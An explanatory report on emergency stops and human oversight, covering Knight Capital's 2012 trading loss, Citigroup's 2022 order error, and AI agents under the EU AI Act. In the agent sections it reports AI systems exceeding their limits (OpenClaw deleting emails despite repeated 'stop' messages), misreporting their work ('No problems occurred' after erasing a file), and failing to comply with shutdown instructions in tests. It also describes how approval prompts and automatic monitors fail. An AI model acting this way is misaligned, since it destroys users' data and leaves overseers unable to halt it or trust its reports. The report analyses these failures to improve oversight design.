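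Messages that close off an area also need protection, because one forged message could affect a whole fleet. California lets officials send them by "commonly available communication methods", which makes them easy to send in an emergency but also easier to forge. Companies must certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. An automatic check of the sender's identity would use almost none of the two-minute limit, but a check by telephone could use most of it.

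## Automated share trading and the Knight Capital loss

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its trading system kept buying and selling shares for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. By contrast, the driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut stood still while they waited for staff to answer.

The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

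### An update that missed one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten orders for 100 shares each, count the shares bought and stop at 1,000.

In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares of a customer's order had been filled, and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg was switched on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

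In July 2012 Knight updated the router to support a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The update reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code so that the flag would switch on the new function instead. But a technician failed to copy the update to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked that all eight had it.

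Knight had a warning before trading began. From about 8:01 am, an internal system emailed a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled", and the emails named the router. The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The wording may not have helped, since a message that an obsolete function is disabled can suggest that nothing is wrong. The 89 minutes before the market opened were the longest period anyone had that day to correct the error, and doing so then would have cost almost nothing.

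When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. By the time Knight stopped it, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. The average loss was about $10.2 million a minute, which gives a rough idea of what each minute of investigation cost. The actual loss did not build up evenly, because it depended on share prices and on what Knight eventually got for the shares.

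### Why removing the new code made matters worse

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate of growth, the position would have passed the limit in less than a second.

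The monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where a given position came from. Like the 737 MAX crews, they could see the effects of the fault but not its cause.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the exchanges. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a reasonable guess because the trouble had started on the code's first day. Those servers needed the new code to handle the flag correctly, and without it, flagged orders activated Power Peg there too.

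Rolling back to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad update, because that version worked the day before. Here it had worked only because no orders carried the flag. Customers' flagged orders kept arriving after the rollback, and the old version could not handle them. If the servers shared these orders equally, the rollback would have raised the number mishandled eightfold. The SEC does not give the actual split or the time of the rollback, so how much of the loss the rollback caused is unknown.

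Switching off one part of a system helps only if that part is at fault, and a wrong diagnosis can lead operators to switch off a part that is working. Disconnecting the whole router would have needed no diagnosis, just as the 737's cutout switches stop the stabilizer motor whatever is commanding it. It would also have interrupted service for customers whose orders were going through correctly. But Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of investigation cost about $100 million. The SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

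Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Limits, kill functions and trading halts

The US Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to guard against this kind of accident by preventing orders that would exceed preset financial limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

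Knight had an automatic limit on the price of orders, but it didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. It would have been a poor safeguard anyway, because it would have allowed a hundred-share order at a normal price no matter how many had already been sent. Knight needed to compare the total leaving the router with the total customers had ordered.

The European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff switches the system back on.

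The same regulation requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that one decision must be enough to withdraw the orders, though the firm need not have a single button for this. Cancelling orders doesn't prevent a faulty algorithm from sending more, so firms also need a way to shut the algorithm down.

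Firms' monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time. If staff then took two minutes to decide and act, the loss would have grown by another $20 million. An automatic limit avoids this delay because people make the decision beforehand, when they set the limit.

Exchanges can themselves reject orders outside a permitted price range or halt trading. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), they must also be able to cancel a firm's orders, for example when the firm cannot cancel them and asks the exchange to do it.

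| Control | What triggers it | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | An order exceeds a fixed limit | No |
| Throttle | A strategy has run too many times | No, but restarting does |
| Soft block | An order exceeds a lower, warning limit | Yes, the trader can override it |
| Real-time alert | Trading looks abnormal | Yes, staff have to respond |
| Kill function | The firm decides to withdraw orders | Yes |
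| Exchange price band | An order's price is outside the band | No |
| Exchange trading halt | A large price move, or a decision by the exchange | Only if the exchange has to decide |

Exchange controls based on price can miss a firm's mistake. The SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 10 per cent in 37 of the 154 stocks. If exchanges had halted trading in any stock that moved by more than 10 per cent, a threshold used here only for illustration, Knight could have kept trading in most of the others.

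### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. Two British regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, and their notices describe how the order got through.

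According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the size of the order in only one field. That field normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

The system then opened a box containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the rest, which would have filled about 40 screens. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader could not override these, and they stopped $248 billion of the orders.

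The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because the software lacked the price data to calculate one. A line showing that the order was more than 4,000 times the desk's $100 million warning limit would have been much more useful than the other 710. Software that cannot calculate a total could block the order until someone supplies the missing price.

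But too many warnings cannot be the whole explanation, because the trader clicked "OK" on a second box that listed the number of remaining orders and their correct total value, about $196 billion. The notices don't explain why the trader did this, but someone who confirms orders all day may stop reading even a short box.

Monitoring staff did not catch the mistake either. One team, covering for absent colleagues, received 284 alerts within six seconds and did not pass them on. It was calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended, which hid the size of the problem. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

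The trader noticed something wrong at 09:07, about ten minutes after selling began, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European shares had fallen just over 4 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million.

It could have lost far more, but the trading algorithm spread its sales over the day, so in those 14 minutes it sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion it had received. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders. The slow pace gave the trader time to react, which Knight's staff never had once the market opened.

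A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped it entirely. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had only a $2 billion limit on each of the order's 349 parts. The average part was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. Automatic limits work without anyone having to react, but staff have to keep them at the right level. Another control suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far, but staff had loosened it from 5 to 15 per cent early in the pandemic and never reviewed the change.

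### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses several of these weaknesses. It is not binding, but it tells national regulators how to interpret the existing rules. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders should not be able to bypass them by splitting an order into smaller ones.

ESMA also recommends requiring active input to override a soft block, such as entering the order's details again. This is better than a single click, but a trader who put a number in the wrong field could repeat the mistake. Having to type the order's total value would make the trader read it at least once.

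When an algorithm splits up an order, ESMA expects firms to check the running total against the original order, so that the algorithm cannot get stuck in a loop. In the earlier example, this check would have stopped Power Peg at 1,000 shares. The check would have had to be separate from Power Peg's code, because Knight had disabled Power Peg's own counter by moving it.

According to the briefing, some firms now use AI to generate the signals that their trading algorithms act on, often with no human intervention. ESMA wants firms to set their limits with the full range of possible signals in mind. A limit on total value is useful because it works even if nobody understands why the AI signalled a trade. Firms that use another company's algorithm must also be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

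Exchange controls are changing too. CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies* describes draft standards from April 2025 that would require European trading venues to have trading halts, price limits or similar mechanisms. In the United States, the SEC approved temporary price bands for overnight trading on 5 August 2026, as exchanges prepared to open 23 hours a day, five days a week. Automatic limits will matter more at night if fewer people are monitoring trading.

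The Market Access Rule has changed little. In June 2026 the SEC proposed removing several other trading rules, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the changes to the Market Access Rule as conforming amendments, which bring its wording into line with the rest.

### When a sudden stop does harm

A kill function cannot undo completed trades. When Knight stopped trading, it still held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, whose value kept changing with share prices.

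Stopping halfway can also create a new risk. Suppose a firm sells a client a $100 million contract that pays out if share prices rise, and starts buying the same shares to protect itself. If a kill function stops the buying halfway, a 2 per cent rise in prices will cost the firm $1 million on the shares it has not bought. Other investors may suffer too, because they have fewer offers to choose from when a firm as large as Knight suddenly withdraws, and prices may jump.

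These are good reasons to plan a stop in advance, but not to delay one while mistaken orders are going out. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. If it had stopped after one minute, it would have had far fewer shares to dispose of and would have disturbed the market much less.

The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the remaining orders and positions. A firm can block new orders immediately and then close its positions over several hours, much as some factory machines brake under power before switching off.

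A firm can also limit the disruption by stopping only the faulty algorithm. The regulation therefore requires firms to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. But if staff can't identify the source quickly, a selective stop has the same weakness as Knight's attempted repair. A firm could give staff one minute to find the source and then disconnect the whole router automatically.

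Trading halts involve a similar compromise, because they give people time to find a mistake but prevent anyone from selling. Under the new American overnight rules, a halted share will not reopen during that session, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings*. An investor who urgently needs to sell must wait. Price bands are less disruptive, since trading can continue at any price inside them.

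## AI agents on computers and the stop button in European law

A trading firm can limit its algorithm's orders in advance because it knows what kind of orders to expect. An AI agent on a computer may sort an inbox and then repair a database, so it is harder for its user to decide in advance what the agent must never do.

An agent combines a language model with a program called a harness. The user describes a task in ordinary words, and the model plans a step and requests a tool, such as a command that edits a file, searches a mailbox or makes a payment. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session can run through hundreds of these cycles, usually with the user's access rights.

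Users may see progress reports, permission prompts, a pause or stop control, and a log of what the agent did, but few products document all four. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run autonomously had no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw an agent from use. Ten of the 30 agents provided a detailed record of their actions.

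Progress reports are weak feedback because the model writes them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among those that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Users therefore need a log that records actual changes and doesn't rely on the model's description. These figures don't show how common such failures are, because people mostly post about failures.

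### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She had told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts reproduced by Willison (2026). The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of a long session to fit the amount of text its model can process. Yue said the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

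OpenClaw takes instructions by chat message. At 6:00 pm Yue asked it what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended all its processes there.

The agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. Mail in a trash folder is often recoverable, so the permanent loss may have been smaller than the agent's message suggests.

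The cause is also less certain than most retellings imply. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one.

Whatever the cause, the approval step existed only as a sentence in the model's input. If the harness had refused to run any delete command until Yue pressed a button, compaction could not have removed that requirement. Giving the agent permission to read email but not delete it would also have prevented unapproved deletions.

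OpenClaw had a stop control that Yue could have reached from her phone. PC Gamer quoted a reply on X explaining that the word "stop" by itself would abort the run, and that users had to repeat it if several tasks were queued. Yue's screenshots show her using the word only inside longer messages. A few exact phrases typed in the chat box therefore controlled the harness, while everything else went to the model as more text to consider. Nothing in the screenshots indicates whether a message would go to the harness or the model.

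Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, and made the software ignore punctuation at the end of a phrase. The release notes do not mention the incident. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of Yue's messages, but not "stop deleting my emails". By default, the software still passes a message like that to the model during the run.

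Exact matching keeps a task such as "stop the newsletter going to Anna" from triggering an emergency stop. A visible stop button would also avoid this ambiguity, and a frightened user would not have to remember a phrase. OpenClaw's instructions for background processes have a more serious weakness, because users have to ask the agent to end the process, which makes the stop depend on the model again.

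Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, 56 of which involved instructions that the agent did not follow. In 28 of those, the instruction had been lost during compaction, so even a better model could not have followed it. Some models have also failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests. A stop control should therefore end the process without relying on the model to comply.

### How often people approve and interrupt

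Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asked for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, which is a move towards supervised autonomy.

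That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 per cent, users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

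Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, well past the half-hour limit Bainbridge gave for effective monitoring.

Users who receive permission prompts nearly always accept them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent, and an earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put it at 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they still have to read it to decide that.

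### Whether human review catches mistakes

Anthropic tested the prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. An automatic check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers refused six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

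Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default for most individual and team plans. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, and someone working on a live customer database would probably read the prompts more carefully. The effect of repetition is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

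Working programmers show a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects and period, approval of changes written by people fell, so general leniency does not explain the rise. The reviewers may have learned which agents to trust. The results do not show whether the extra approvals let through more faults.

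The best evidence in favour of individual approval comes from people outside the software industry. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

Participants who approved every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach. Those who saw only the actions that an automatic check flagged blocked 54 per cent. A third group, which set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked only 40 per cent. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants reported a high level of control under all three designs, so a user's confidence is poor evidence that a control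 works.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. For example, nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, though Yan counted it as overreach.

People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, probably because the task was easier. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, the descriptions were in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary use of a coding agent.

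The automatic check also did better in real sessions, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

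The automatic check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In these cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people, rather than the automatic check, review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Together, these studies support human review of a few important decisions much more strongly than review of every step. They don't support removing people altogether, since a person often knows something the agent doesn't, such as which customer has already complained.

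Organisations can also make review more effective. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test items to check that reviewers are alert, moving them between tasks, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work. These methods suit a company better than someone using an agent alone at home. A company whose staff supervise many agents also needs to plan for surges in requests, like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

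### What to use instead of constant prompts

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, the build could read the user's login key, but the prompt shows only the familiar command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) states more generally that a prompt does not ensure that the user understands the request.

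Limiting an agent's permissions to its task protects the user even when nobody is watching. An agent that summarises email needs to read messages but not delete them. The limit has to cover every way of performing a forbidden action. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools did not cover its general command line, so an agent that could not delete a file with a built-in tool could delete it from the command line. A permission enforced by the mail service or the operating system is harder to bypass.

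Tight limits also block legitimate work, and users respond by loosening them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing permissions for it, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Another approach is to ask for confirmation only before irreversible steps, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible. If an agent took 1,000 actions a week, checking each one for ten seconds would take its user almost three hours. At Anthropic's rate, eight of those actions would be irreversible, and the user could check each of them for a minute in eight minutes total.

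Identifying those eight is difficult. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) drafted ratings for 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft. Nearly all the others were more severe. The ratings depend heavily on whether they take into account people who might see a change before someone reverses it.

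Selective confirmation may not reduce the number of prompts much either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval prompts, slightly more than the 1,895 from a simple rule requiring approval before any change. In recordings of successful attacks, however, their rules would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, compared with 18 under the simple rule. That improvement came entirely from treating web requests as a way for data to leak out.

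Reversibility also doesn't measure how much harm an action does before it is reversed. A hospital's booking system is easy to switch back on, but patients may miss appointments while it is off.

Undo works best when the agent's changes stay separate until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps them separate. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The user reviews the outcome once instead of approving each command, but users could come to accept a list of 300 changed files as automatically as they approve prompts.

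Without such preparation, undo is much less reliable. Of the reported cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent were at least partly unrecoverable. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to put it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Restoring an old copy can also destroy other people's work. If an agent damages a shared document at nine o'clock and a colleague adds a page at ten, restoring the version from before nine deletes the new page. Software can often merge the two versions if the changes are in different paragraphs, but someone has to decide what to keep if they overlap. An undo button should therefore show what it will and won't restore. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview that marks the effects the system can't automatically reverse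 or offset.

### Stopping halfway through a payment or a database change

Suppose an agent is paying 40 invoices, and its user presses stop after it sends the 18th payment but before the bank replies. Seventeen payments have gone through, 22 have not started, and the status of the 18th is unknown. Ending the process prevents more payments, but it doesn't show the user which suppliers have been paid.

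A safe state would list all three groups and block any retry of the 18th payment until someone has checked with the bank. Otherwise, the agent could pay the supplier twice if it restarted from a point saved before that payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes duplicated irreversible actions after a restart as a known failure. Giving each payment a unique reference helps because the bank can then recognise and reject a duplicate.

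Databases have a better solution for their own changes, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent is moving 10,000 customer records between tables in one transaction and the user stops it halfway, the database can discard the incomplete move and leave the original records in place.

This becomes harder when a task involves several systems. *CoAgent* (2026) divides each tool into three parts: one saves whatever a reversal would need, one makes the change, and one can reverse it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool would save a copy, because nothing can reconstruct the data afterwards.

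External emails and payments cannot be reversed this way. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) proposes making an agent's changes in a separate copy and holding external messages in an outbox until the system has checked the task. If the user presses stop before then, the system can discard the changes and the messages. Holding messages causes delay, and some tasks cannot wait. For example, an agent arranging a trip may need to book the flight before it knows which hotel nights to reserve.

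For those tasks, the designer can pair each step with one that offsets it, such as a booking with a cancellation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) connects this approach to the saga pattern, a database technique from 1987. An offsetting step may not restore the original position. The airline may charge a fee for the cancellation, and a customer who receives a correction has still read the first message. Kill functions in finance cannot undo completed trades either.

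Designers can reduce the problem by putting irreversible steps last. An agent that prepares all 40 payments, checks the totals and then asks for approval is safe to stop until it sends the first one. The harness should also do any clean-up with steps written in advance, because otherwise a user who pressed stop because the model was making mistakes has to trust it to improvise the clean-up.

### What Article 14 requires

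Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, lists five things overseers must be able to do. The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that screens job applicants and sends rejection letters.

| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | Example for the hiring agent |
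|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Notice that rejections have doubled since yesterday |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that reviewers tend to accept its rankings |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 60 is a percentage or a rank |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list |
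| Intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | Stop further letters and see which have already gone |

The stop requirement is better than a simple demand for an off switch because it covers whether the system halts in a safe state. But the article doesn't define a safe state or limit how long the stop may take. A button that halted the hiring agent after another 500 letters might still satisfy a lenient assessor. A chat message that the model could ignore should not count, since the procedure has to allow the system to come to a halt.

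The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency, which a company might try to satisfy with a paragraph in a manual. That awareness does little for someone who has already clicked through 50 approval prompts. The general duty to make oversight effective gives regulators a stronger basis for objecting to a design that overwhelms people with approval requests.

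All five requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The company that supplies the system can build the measures in, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. That flexibility makes sense for an agent that works inside a customer's database, because the customer may be the only one able to restore the data. It also means the supplier's stop button could work while the customer has no plan for changes the agent left half-finished.

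When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the Act normally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check is useful only if it is independent, because two officers who both see the system's high-confidence match may make the same mistake.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and running critical infrastructure. An agent is not high-risk just because it acts by itself, so the article would not normally cover one that tidies a personal inbox, like Yue's. The separate Machinery Regulation now sets the oversight rules for machinery.

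The July 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, companies can use the article as a design guide but don't have to comply with it.

Laws elsewhere often have no equivalent. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares stop-button provisions, finds none in New York's RAISE Act or Utah's AI Policy Act. China's interim rules on generative AI require providers to stop producing and transmitting illegal content, which is a different duty from letting a user halt an agent.

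Technical standards could settle some of what Article 14 leaves open. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on human oversight. ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how people observe a system's state and take control of it. Some agent developers already follow ISO/IEC 42001, but it deals with how an organisation manages AI, so following it would not show that a particular stop button works.

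A standard for agents could require testers to press stop at random points during a set of payments or database changes. They would measure how long the agent kept starting new actions, then check whether the log matched what had changed and whether the agent repeated any actions after a restart.
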